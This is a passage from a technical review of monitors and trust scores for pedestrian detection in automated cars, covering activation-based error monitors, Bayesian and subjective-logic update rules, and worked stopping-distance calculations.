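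The test used the 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse described earlier. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, c-flow flagged 88% of the misses that occurred less than two seconds before a possible collision, and at most 1% of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged at least 94% of these misses and at most 2% of the correct detections. The test did not compare c-flow with another monitor, and the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing the scores on these tracks, so c-flow would probably do worse on new data.

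These rates also come from an easier task than the one on the road. For missed pedestrians, the researchers used boxes drawn by human labellers. With guessed boxes instead, c-flow still identified about 97% of the misses it had found with the labelled ones. But the false-alarm rate covers only pedestrians whom the detector had found. A car would calculate c-flow after a box disappeared and would have to distinguish a missed pedestrian from one who had left the scene, and the experiment included no pedestrians who had left.

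A low score can also be a warning about a correct detection. Of 35 correct detections with low scores, 14 had inaccurate boxes, 12 were of distant pedestrians and 9 were of partly hidden ones. Like any score based on past frames, c-flow can't help with a pedestrian the detector has never reported.

### Signals inside the network

A detector processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. A pedestrian may affect these activations even if the detector never produces a box for her. A monitor can learn which patterns of activations tend to accompany missed detections.

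Keser and Knoll built a monitor of this kind for camera detectors. To train it, they ran a finished detector on labelled images it had not been trained on, and marked a frame as an error if at least one real object had no matching box. The monitor takes the activations from four stages of the detector and averages each feature map (a grid of activations for one learned pattern) into a single number. A small transformer network then learns how much weight to give each stage and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the frame.

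They tested the monitor on two collections of street images, KITTI and BDD100K, counting people and vehicles together. The table gives the AUROC and detection rate for the monitor and two baselines, one using only the confidence scores and the other using only the last of the four stages.

| Images and detector | Confidence scores | Last stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854, 82% | 0.891, 94% | 0.912, 79% |
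| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735, 69% | 0.793, 80% | 0.842, 80% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798, 58% | 0.774, 67% | 0.805, 87% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701, 84% | 0.697, 96% | 0.716, 97% |

The four-stage monitor has the highest AUROC in every row. But with DETR on KITTI, it missed 21% of the error frames, while the last-stage monitor missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the alarm threshold and an uneven mix of frames with and without errors. They give no false-alarm rate, but judging by their F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision, about 38% of the alarms with Faster R-CNN were false on KITTI and 31% on BDD100K.

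On BDD100K, the advantage over plain confidence scores is small, at less than 0.02 in both rows. The confidence scores have a slightly higher AUROC than the last stage there, but the last stage has a higher detection rate at the chosen threshold.

*TRIM* applies the idea to lidar and to sequences of frames. It monitors CenterPoint, a common lidar detector, by calculating the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations in each channel of the chosen layers. The best version uses two early layers, which give 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes these numbers for four frames in a row, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object in the latest frame. The estimate covers cars, trucks and bicycles as well as pedestrians, but only up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

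The test used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and 918 of them contained a miss. Compared with giving the same monitor only one frame, the extra frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a detection rate of 95%, they lowered the false-alarm rate from 81.8% to 75.9%.

The improvement is real, but the monitor would be very hard to use as an alarm. When it is set to detect 95% of the frames with a miss, it flags about 870 of those 918 frames, but also about 3,900 of the 5,101 frames without a miss. At a 50% detection rate, it still raises false alarms in 24% of the frames without a miss, or about 1,200. A car that braked at each alarm would brake in most frames at the first setting and in more than a quarter of them at the second.

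Most of the benefit of using earlier frames comes from a single one, half a second before the current frame. In tests with a third layer included, the AUROC rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two, and barely changed as more were added, up to eight. The monitor could also predict a miss 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it could detect a current one. This may be partly because misses persist, so a monitor that detects a current miss is often right about the next frames too.

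Both monitors give one result for the whole frame. An alarm does not show whether the missed object is the woman at the kerb or a parked truck, and it gives no position for the car to keep its distance from.

### Conditions in which the detector is known to err

A monitor can also ignore the detector's output and check whether the car is in conditions where the detector has often failed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* does this with fuzzy rules, which allow an image to belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1. The inputs are the weather, the type of street, the time of day, and the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. The software sorts past images into groups with similar conditions, each with a typical example p, and calculates how well new conditions o fit a group of spread σ:

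$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \|o - p\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Similarity is 1 when conditions are identical to the example and 0.5 when they differ from it by σ. Each group has a rule that links its conditions to reliable or unreliable detection. The software was trained on 6,127 images from BDD100K and formed ten groups, two of which it linked to missed objects. One was clear nights on city streets with very dark, low-contrast images, and the other was overcast days on city streets. An engineer can read these rules and exclude the unreliable conditions from the car's permitted use, which is difficult to do with thousands of activations.

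In the earlier stopped-car example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash. At the study's assumed ten frames per second, the monitor has 1.4 seconds from the first miss to prevent the crash. But the study's safety calculation assumes that every missed stopped car leads to a collision.

The monitor performed poorly in the test. Judging by the published figures, it flagged about 4% of the frames with a missed object and 2.5% of the frames without one. A baseline that raised alarms at random flagged about half of the frames with a miss and 39% of the others. These rates are approximate because the published figures are inconsistent. The share of frames with a miss should be the same for every monitor, but it works out to 40% for some and 47% for others. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses of a stopped car, though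 the test contained only about a dozen.

These figures do not support the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it does raise few needless alarms. Its designers reply that little safety was left to gain because the test already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. This is plausible for the rare hazardous misses, but it doesn't fit the overall result, since about 40% of the remaining frames contained a missed object that the monitor did not flag.

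Ferreira and colleagues explain such results more generally. Monitoring the input works when the permitted conditions are clearly defined and the detector is reliable within them. It can reveal water on the lens or poor light, but tends to miss an unfamiliar object in ordinary weather. The fuzzy monitor also used weather and street labels that came with the images. A car would have to infer these, which could introduce more errors.

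### When the monitor fails too

Most of these monitors are learned models, and they often use the same data as the detector. If a pedestrian in dark clothes does not change the detector's activations, a monitor that uses only those activations cannot flag the miss. Darkness also degrades optical flow from the same camera. Ferreira and colleagues report that experiments on monitors conflict, and that in one earlier comparison, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

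In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether access to a network's internal signals helps a monitor at all. They used LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, and VAD, which plans the car's path from camera images, but did not test pedestrian detection. For each network, they trained one monitor on internal signals, another on information available outside the network, and, in most tests, a third on both.

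For LaneSegNet, an error meant that the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The AUROC was 0.780 for the monitor that used internal signals, 0.825 for the one that used only the predicted lanes, and 0.811 for the one that used both. For VAD, an error meant that the planned path differed from a human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. The AUROC was 0.868 for internal signals, 0.924 for the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, and 0.917 for all of these together.

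The VAD comparison is slightly unfair because the planned path is part of how the error is defined. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with errors that depend on information hidden from the outside monitor. For paths that touched the edge of the road, the outside monitor still scored higher, 0.818 against 0.780. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70. Adding internal signals did not bring a statistically clear improvement in any of the tests.

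The audit also shows that a monitor can score well without recognising errors. VAD's planned heading was wrong more often in turns, so a monitor that used only the driving command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance. Similarly, crowded frames are more likely to contain a missed pedestrian, so a pedestrian monitor might learn to raise an alarm on crowded streets whether or not the detector has missed anyone.

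*TRIM* does not discuss the audit, but it partly answers it by arguing that the detector's confidence is not enough, because a miss may leave no candidate detection in the output. The LaneSegNet test excluded missed lanes, the closest equivalent to missed pedestrians, because it measured only lanes that the network had found and matched to real ones. Advani and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two networks and used simple monitors, and that more complex monitors might extract more from the internal signals.

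The audit therefore shows that designers of activation monitors for pedestrians have used weak baselines, but it does not refute the monitors themselves. Neither *TRIM* nor Keser and Knoll compare their monitors with one trained on the detector's full output, including the number, size and position of the boxes. The closest baseline is Keser and Knoll's monitor of confidence scores, which came within 0.02 of their own method on BDD100K.

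TRIM takes little compute and is meant to be one signal used alongside other evidence, not a safety mechanism on its own. At its default threshold, it raised no alarm on about a third of the frames that contained a miss, or about 5% of all frames. The published figures don't show whether these frames were scattered or consecutive. If they were consecutive, combining the alarms over several frames would not reveal the miss either.

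## How is evidence from many frames combined into a score that changes?

A trust score gets an initial value when a track begins, and an update rule changes it after every frame. Suppose the tracker follows the woman at the kerb for ten frames, or one second. It matches a detection to her track in the first five frames, finds no match in the next three, and matches one again in the last two. A frame with a match is a hit and a frame without one is a miss. On the road, the car can't tell whether a miss occurred because the detector failed to detect her or because nobody is there.

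### A running average

The simplest rule keeps part of the old score and adds part of the new evidence:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \operatorname{sat}_{[0,1]}(a\,\tau_t + b\,e_{t+1})$$

τ is the trust score, e is the new evidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and "sat" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Ejaz and Inoue use this rule to score how attentive a pedestrian is, but the evidence could also be whether the detector found the pedestrian. With a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and a starting score of 0, the five hits raise the score to 0.67, the three misses lower it to 0.34, and the last two hits raise it to 0.58.

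When a and b add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the evidence. With a = 0.8, each frame loses a fifth of its weight with every new frame, so about half is left after three. Other choices of a and b can give odd results. Under constant evidence e, the score settles at be/(1 − a), capped at 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, even perfect evidence never raises the score above 0.5. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, constant evidence of 0.5 eventually raises it to 1, so a mediocre detector would be fully trusted.

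Ejaz and Inoue also describe a setting with a = 1 and a small b, in which the score never falls. This may suit eye contact, because a pedestrian who has seen the car will probably remember it. It doesn't suit a detector, because with b = 0.05, twenty hits would raise the score from 0 to 1 and no number of misses would lower it again.

### The probability that someone is there

The existence probability is the chance that a track corresponds to a real object. Bayes' rule updates it from two properties of the detector: the hit rate P<sub>D</sub>, which is the chance of a detection when a pedestrian is there, and the false-alarm rate P<sub>F</sub>, which is the chance of a detection at the same place when nobody is there. The rule is easiest to write in odds, the probability that she is there divided by the probability that she is not:

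$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \Lambda_t\,\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}, \qquad \Lambda_t = \begin{cases} P_D/P_F & \text{after a hit} \\ (1-P_D)/(1-P_F) & \text{after a miss} \end{cases}$$

With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, each hit multiplies the odds by 9 and each miss divides them by 9. From even odds, five hits give odds of 59,049 to 1, a probability of 0.99998. Three misses then reduce the odds to 81 to 1 (0.988), and two more hits raise them to 6,561 to 1 (0.9998). Classical trackers confirm new tracks with likelihood ratios of this kind, as Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) note in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*.

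A more detailed version also considers where the detection falls. In *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2022) model a sensor that sometimes misses the object and also produces false detections at random places. They assume that exactly one object is present, so they don't estimate whether it exists. But the same model gives an existence probability if the alternative is that every detection is false. For a single detection at place z, the odds then change by the factor

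$$\Lambda = (1-P_D) + P_D\,\frac{g(z)}{\lambda}$$

where g(z) is the density of true detections at z and λ is the density of false ones. The simulated sensor has a hit rate of 0.9 and a position error with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres in each direction. Suppose there is also one false detection per 100 square metres in each frame, and the predicted position is exact. A detection at the predicted position then multiplies the odds by about 26. One that is 2 metres away multiplies them by 0.83, so it slightly lowers the probability that the tracked pedestrian is there.

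A blurred frame should change the odds less than a sharp one. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) describes a way to do this when making decisions from images that only partly reveal the situation. As the perception model becomes less certain, the software moves the model's output towards a uniform distribution, which favours no possibility over another. Above an uncertainty of 0.5, the software discards the output. Applied to the woman's track, this would move the factor for a hit from 9 towards 1, the value that leaves the odds unchanged.

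### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a calculus that keeps track of how much evidence supports a score. It starts from the number of hits r and misses s:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The constant W is usually 2, and a larger W makes the uncertainty shrink more slowly. A new track has an uncertainty of 1. After the five hits, belief is 0.71 and uncertainty is 0.29. After the three misses, belief is 0.50, disbelief is 0.30 and uncertainty is 0.20. After all ten frames, belief is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.17.

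To get a single score, the software divides the uncertainty according to a base rate p<sub>0</sub>, the probability it would assume without any evidence:

$$E = \text{belief} + p_0 \times \text{uncertainty} = \frac{r+p_0W}{r+s+W}$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the score is 0.86 after five hits, 0.60 after three misses and 0.67 at the end.

Each opinion matches a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible hit rate is. The distribution's two parameters are r + p<sub>0</sub>W and s + (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)W. After the ten frames, these are 8 and 4, which give a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With 70 hits and 30 misses, the mean would be 0.70, but the standard deviation would be only 0.05.

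Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* that this extra information matters most when there is little evidence. A new track and a track with 50 hits and 50 misses both have a score of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.02. The car has no evidence about the new track, while it has good evidence that the detector finds the other object only half the time.

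### Why the scores differ

| Rule | After five hits | After three misses | After two more hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Evidence counts | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Existence probability | 0.99998 | 0.988 | 0.9998 |

The scores differ mainly because they estimate different things. The counts estimate how often the detector finds the woman, and 7 frames out of 10 is not very good. The same 7 hits are strong evidence that she exists, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and independent errors would hardly ever report a pedestrian in an empty spot that often. The running average is closer to a recent hit rate, and it is low here partly because it starts at 0. If it started at 0.5, it would be 0.84, 0.43 and 0.63.

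The rules also differ in whether the order of the frames affects the score. With 7 hits and 3 misses in any order, the counts give 0.67 and the existence probability is 0.9998. The running average ends at 0.79 if the misses come first, but at 0.40 if they come last. This difference matters for a controller because three misses in the latest frames may mean that the detector is failing now.

A threshold that suits one rule therefore doesn't suit another. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, which scores other vehicles' reports, uses a threshold of 0.1 for its own method and 0.8 for Hallyburton and Pajic's in its experiments.

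### Errors that repeat

The existence probability of 0.9998 is too high because the calculation treats each frame as an independent test. Suppose the average hit and false-alarm rates are still 0.9 and 0.1, but errors persist as in the earlier stopped-car example. After a miss, the detector misses again in the next frame 90% of the time, and a false detection also repeats 90% of the time.

The first hit still multiplies the odds by 9. But to keep the average hit rate at 0.9, the chance that one hit follows another must be 98.9% for a real pedestrian, compared with 90% if nobody is there. The second hit therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.1. After five hits, the existence probability is 0.93, compared with 0.99998 if frames are treated as independent. It falls to 0.55 after the three misses and ends at 0.92, or odds of 12 to 1, compared with 6,561 to 1 under independence.

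The evidence counts have the same problem, because ten similar frames reduce the uncertainty as much as ten independent ones. One remedy is to count each frame as less than a full observation. In *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information*, Müller, Gabb and Buchholz (2019) do this when they score a roadside unit, a fixed station that sends cars a list of nearby road users. One of their tests compares the reported positions with where road users normally appear on the map. They multiply the belief from each agreement by 0.1. With W = 2, about 15 agreements then equal one full observation.

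Another remedy is to average opinions from dependent sources instead of adding up their evidence. Suppose two frames each give a belief of 1/3 and an uncertainty of 2/3. Adding their evidence gives a belief of 1/2 and an uncertainty of 1/2. Averaging leaves both values unchanged, so the repeated frame does not reduce the uncertainty. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) also choose between such formulas in *PaTAS*, depending on whether the sources are correlated. Their system scores whether a neural network's output rests on reliable inputs and parameters, but it does not combine frames over time.

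An engineer can also learn the relation between past frames and errors from recorded data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) applies this idea to traffic-sign recognition. An uncertainty wrapper is a program that estimates how uncertain each output of a finished model is. The time-series version stores the outputs for one sign and calculates features of the whole series, which might include the share of earlier frames that agree with the current result. A second model turns these features into an uncertainty estimate. If its training data contain errors that repeat across frames, it can learn that five agreeing frames are weaker evidence than five independent observations. This wrapper estimates uncertainty about which sign the car has seen, so a pedestrian version would need its own data on false detections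 and misses.

### Forgetting old evidence

Without forgetting, a score based on evidence counts reacts slowly once the record is long. After 1,000 hits, ten misses in a row lower the score only from 0.999 to 0.989. Over the same ten misses, a running average with a = 0.8 falls from 1 to 0.11.

*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) argues that trust should fade into uncertainty over time, because a sensor that worked well long ago may have degraded since. The paper scores agents that exchange information, but a car's own camera can degrade too.

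Hallyburton and Pajic achieve this by moving both parameters of the Beta distribution, here called A and B, back towards their starting values at every step:

$$A_t = (1-\omega)A_{t-1} + \omega A_0, \qquad B_t = (1-\omega)B_{t-1} + \omega B_0$$

Suppose the ten-frame track has parameters 8 and 4, the starting values are 1 and 1, and ω is 0.1. After another ten frames with no evidence either way, the parameters are about 3.4 and 2.0. The score falls only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63, but the uncertainty more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36. A controller that used only the score would not detect that the evidence was getting old.

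Hallyburton and Pajic score the tracks in a network of cars and roadside sensors, and they also score the agents that supply the data. Their track score is close to the one a single car needs, because it reflects whether the object exists and whether its estimated position and speed are right. But the evidence comes from agreement between agents, which a car on its own does not have.

An existence probability needs forgetting for a different reason. Under the simple rule, a track with 1,000 hits would take 1,000 misses to return to even odds. A tracker can avoid this by allowing for the chance that the pedestrian leaves. If it assumes a 1% chance per frame, the existence probability of a well-established track falls to 0.92 after one miss, 0.52 after two and 0.11 after three. The probability drops quickly when someone has left, but it drops just as quickly when a pedestrian who is still there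 goes undetected for 0.3 seconds, which is dangerous. The error again comes from treating the misses as independent.

A missing detection counts as evidence only if the sensor could have seen the pedestrian. Hallyburton and Pajic use lidar measurements to work out which areas each agent can see, and don't penalise an agent for missing an object outside those areas. If a van blocks the view of the woman at the kerb, the uncertainty about her should increase, but the disbelief should not.

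### Falling quickly and recovering slowly

Many designers want trust to be harder to gain than to lose. With evidence counts, the easiest way to do this is to give misses more weight. If each miss counts three times, the ten-frame example gives scores of 0.86, 0.38 and 0.44 instead of 0.86, 0.60 and 0.67.

Müller and colleagues tried this on a real road. At 6.8 seconds into one recording, the car detected a bicycle that the roadside unit had not reported. The unit's score dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as it sent correct reports. Here the car could recognise the miss because it could check the unit's reports against its own laser scanner.

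Hallyburton and Pajic also give negative evidence more weight, but only when the evidence is clearly negative, meaning its value is below a threshold. Without the threshold, obviously good evidence could look neutral. For example, if the negative part were always multiplied by nine, evidence with a value of 0.9 would have a positive part of 0.9 and a negative part of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

A stronger penalty catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tested this by raising the penalty in Hallyburton and Pajic's method to two and four times its usual strength. The task was to identify simulated vehicles that reported a nonexistent object. The share of these vehicles identified rose from 11% to 23% and then 36%, while the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged rose from 10% to 19% and then 32%.

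Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, build the difference between gain and loss into the update itself. Their score is the confidence in a claim about a whole detector, such as that it finds enough of the objects in its path. A monitor checks whether each frame in a short window meets a requirement. It counts the frames that do as r and the violations as s, which gives an opinion ω<sup>SPI</sup> for the window. SPI stands for safety performance indicator. The new opinion about the claim is

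$$\omega' = \neg\omega^{SPI} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega^{SPI})$$

The operation ⊕ adds the window's evidence to the old evidence. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so that evidence of violations becomes a challenge to the claim. The operation ⊠ then moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the challenge's strength, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Without violations, the challenge has no strength and belief grows slowly.

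Suppose a claim has 2,334 successes and 106 failures, giving a belief of 0.956, and a new window contains 7 good frames and 3 violations. Adding the counts alone would lower the belief only to 0.955. The window's disbelief is 0.25, so if the challenge removes that share of the belief, the belief drops to 0.72. At ten frames per second, it would then take about 19 minutes without a violation to return to 0.95. Herd and Heinemann describe the rule as deliberately non-Bayesian. They want an immediate response to a violation, even though the result is no longer an exact probability estimate.

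Letting the score fall quickly is cautious only if a low score makes the car more careful. A low score for a detector's reliability might make the car slow down, but a low probability that a pedestrian exists might make the car delete the pedestrian from its list of objects. A designer who wants a cautious car should therefore let the reliability score fall quickly and the existence probability fall slowly.

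### Lost and renamed tracks

A track's score disappears when the tracker deletes the track. Suppose the tracker drops the woman after the third miss and gives her a new identity when the detector finds her again. After two hits, the running average is 0.36 instead of 0.58, and the existence probability is 0.988 instead of 0.9998. But the score from the evidence counts is higher, at 0.75 instead of 0.67, because the new track has no record of the misses. Only the uncertainty, which is 0.50 instead of 0.17, shows how little evidence there is.

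The tracker can also make the opposite mistake. If two pedestrians cross paths and it swaps their identities, each inherits the other's score. Ejaz and Inoue link each score to a tracked identity, so both mistakes can affect their method. The time-series uncertainty wrapper clears its buffer when a new object appears. This is right for a new traffic sign, but it discards useful history if the seemingly new object is the same one as before. The Uber software in Tempe similarly discarded history whenever it reclassified Elaine Herzberg.

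A car could keep the old record for a few seconds and restore it if a pedestrian reappears near the predicted position. If the match is doubtful, the car could restore only part of the evidence and leave the rest as uncertainty. For a new pedestrian, the starting score could come from the detector's general record. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* does something similar when it begins to assess a vehicle's reports about a particular object. The initial score equals the overall trust in the vehicle but carries little weight, so new evidence can soon change it.

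### Scoring a single track

The 2022 study by Griebel and colleagues scores whether a tracker is working as its designers assumed. The tracker is a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and the likely error, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. Such trackers are usually checked with the normalised innovation squared, or NIS. In one dimension, this is the squared gap between the predicted and measured positions, divided by the predicted variance of that gap. A gap of 2 metres with a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre gives an NIS of 4. If values this large keep occurring, the tracker's assumptions are probably wrong.

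Griebel and colleagues collect this evidence in two subjective-logic opinions, one for recent steps and one for the longer term. If the two conflict strongly, the software replaces the long-term opinion with the recent one. Otherwise it merges them, and it also discounts old evidence. It then compares the long-term opinion with a reference opinion that represents the tracker's assumptions. The measure of disagreement is the degree of conflict:

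$$DC = \left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x)-P_B(x)|\right)(1-u_A)(1-u_B)$$

The first factor is the difference between the probabilities in the two opinions, and the other factors reduce the degree of conflict when either opinion is uncertain. In a simplified case, suppose the tracker expects a hit rate of 0.9 and observes 7 hits in 10 frames. The degree of conflict is 0.19. At a 95% confidence level, the study's formula gives an alarm threshold of 0.30 for 10 frames, so there is no alarm. With 70 hits in 100 frames, the conflict is about the same, 0.20, but the threshold is 0.11, so the alarm is raised. The same shortfall is less likely to be due to chance when it is observed over more frames.

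The software calculates one overall score and separate scores for the hit rate, the position error and the number of false detections. Griebel and colleagues tested these scores in 200 simulated runs in which three sensors tracked one object. They disturbed one sensor in three ways without changing the tracker's assumptions.

When the sensor's position noise rose from 0.75 to 3 metres, the overall, hit-rate and position scores all crossed their alarm thresholds. NIS reacted faster but also raised an alarm for a sensor that was working normally. When the number of false detections halved, only the score for false detections clearly showed the change. When the hit rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the hit-rate score quickly raised an alarm, while NIS rose gradually and the overall score stayed below its threshold. Separate scores can therefore reveal a problem that a single score hides, such as a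 drop in the hit rate, which is the problem that matters most for a pedestrian.

This method does not show whether the tracked object is a pedestrian, or even whether it is real. A detector that mistakes the same poster for a person in every frame can produce a track that fits the predictions very well. The study also uses simulated sensors and covers only one object, so it doesn't test what happens when several pedestrians walk close together.

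### Scoring the whole detector

A detector's overall score can stay high while it repeatedly misses one person. If 20 pedestrians are in view and the detector finds the same 19 in every frame, its pooled hit rate is 95%, even if the one it misses is in front of the car. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* found the same effect in reports from other vehicles. Its method keeps separate evidence for each suspicious vehicle-object pair, and the lowest of a vehicle's scores limits how much that vehicle is trusted. Pooling the evidence instead reduced the share of vehicles caught hiding a single object from 90% to 69%.

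The method uses a cumulative sum to select suspicious combinations. The sum rises with each error and falls towards zero with each correct report, so three errors in a row raise it more than three errors with many correct reports between them. This makes it respond to runs of misses that would not show up in an average. The method uses reports from other vehicles to decide what counts as an error, so a car by itself would need a substitute, such as a second sensor.

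An overall score can instead show whether the detector still performs as well as it did in testing. Herd and Heinemann demonstrate this with a traffic cone detector for motorway construction sites. In design-time tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Because the test data might not represent the road well, Herd and Heinemann then increased the uncertainty, which gives new evidence more influence.

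Herd and Heinemann ran the detector in a driving simulator, where the monitor counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor computed a new opinion every ten frames. In one run, the detector missed several cones, probably because others hid them. Confidence in the detector dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end of the run, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night-time run left some uncertainty because it supplied too little evidence. Herd and Heinemann plot these changes but don't test whether the confidence predicts later errors.

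The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which let the monitor identify the cones that the detector had missed. On the road, a car could use alarms from a runtime monitor instead, but an error that the runtime monitor also missed would count as a success and raise the confidence.

The counting rule also has weaknesses. A frame counts as a success if it contains no cones, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the detector. A frame also counts as a success if the detector misses one cone out of three. If the same rule applied to pedestrians, confidence in the detector could rise while it was missing someone in the car's path. The combined number is not a hit rate for cones or for frames, because it mixes design-time counts of cones with operational counts of frames. Herd and Heinemann also assume that the ten-frame windows are independent, although a run of misses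 can last longer than one window. They plan to drop this assumption in later work.

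## How much extra distance does an unreliable detection call for?

An engineer has to convert a unitless trust score into a distance in metres before a controller can use it. The engineer can start with the distance a car needs to stop for a pedestrian detected with certainty, then work out which parts of that distance grow when the detection is doubtful.

### Adding up the distance

When a pedestrian appears in the car's path, the car first travels some way at full speed while its computers and brakes respond. It then needs a braking distance of v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is a constant deceleration. If the software waits for more frames before it accepts the detection, the car travels further at full speed. The car also needs a margin in case the pedestrian is closer than the detection indicates. With a reaction time t<sub>r</sub>, a confirmation time t<sub>c</sub> and a position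 margin m, the avoidance distance (the separation the controller has to keep) is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t_c + m$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s² travels 6.9 metres before it brakes and 16.1 metres while braking, or 23.0 metres in total. Waiting another half second to confirm the detection, which takes five frames at ten frames per second, adds 6.9 metres. A position margin of 1.5 metres brings the total to 31.5 metres.

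| Speed | Certain detection | Doubtful detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | 15.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | 22.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 31.5 m |

A car at 40 km/h with an uncertain detection therefore needs about the same distance as a car at 50 km/h with a certain one. The road surface can affect the distance more than the uncertainty does, since Feifel and colleagues give 45 metres for a slippery road at 50 km/h.

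The detector also has to work at the required distance. In Jiang and colleagues' clear-daylight test, four of the five detectors had an average reliable distance of at least 15.6 metres for the dummy, but none reached 31.5 metres.

### Slowing down or moving over

When a detection is unreliable, a car can also pass the pedestrian with a wider gap. Suppose the woman at the kerb is 1 metre to the side of the car's path and starts walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second when the car is 20 metres away. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and half a second to confirm the detection, the car hits her at about 39 km/h. If the gap is 2 metres, she enters the path later, but the car still hits her. At 30 km/h, the car stops almost 6 metres before it reaches her.

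The car often has little room to move over. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side. A wider gap is more useful when the pedestrian is standing still and her sideways position is uncertain. If she is a metre closer to the lane than the detection indicates, slowing down won't keep the car from hitting her unless it detects the error.

### Doubt about position and doubt about existence

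A single trust score isn't enough to set the distance because it doesn't show which part of the formula should change. In the earlier example, two detections had the same combined probability of 68%, but the main uncertainty was the pedestrian's position in the first and whether there was a pedestrian at all in the second. The first might need a position margin of 3 metres but no confirmation time, which gives 26.0 metres at 50 km/h. The second might need half a second of confirmation but a margin of only 0.5 metres, which gives 30.5 metres at the same speed.

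Doubt about a pedestrian's position always calls for a wider margin, and the margin should depend on how large the error is likely to be. The 1.5 metres above would not cover the 6-metre error in the earlier camera example.

Doubt about existence is harder to convert into a distance. The car could ignore the detection because there may be nobody to avoid, or be careful because there may be somebody. Multiplying the 31.5 metres by an existence probability of 0.3 gives 9.5 metres, which is too short to stop for a real pedestrian. If the distance instead grows as the probability falls, the car stays furthest from the objects least likely to exist.

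The car can avoid this choice by braking gently while it waits for more frames. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the half-second of confirmation, the total at 50 km/h falls from 31.5 to 29.0 metres. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 3.6 km/h.

### Weighing a collision against needless braking

One way to choose between these responses is to compare their expected costs. Suppose slowing gently has a cost of 1, braking hard has a cost of 20 because the driver behind may not react in time, and hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 10,000. Suppose also that, if the pedestrian is real, driving on leads to a collision, slowing gently leaves a 2% chance of one, and braking hard prevents it. If the pedestrian is real with probability p, the expected cost is 10,000p for driving on, 1 + 200p for slowing gently and 20 for braking hard.

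| Existence probability | Drive on | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | 1.01 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 | 20 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 101 | 20 |

Driving on is best only when the probability is below about 0.01%. Slowing gently is best from there to 9.5%, and braking hard is best above that. These penalties are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the penalty for a collision were only 1,000 units, slowing gently would still be better than driving on at any probability above about 0.1%.

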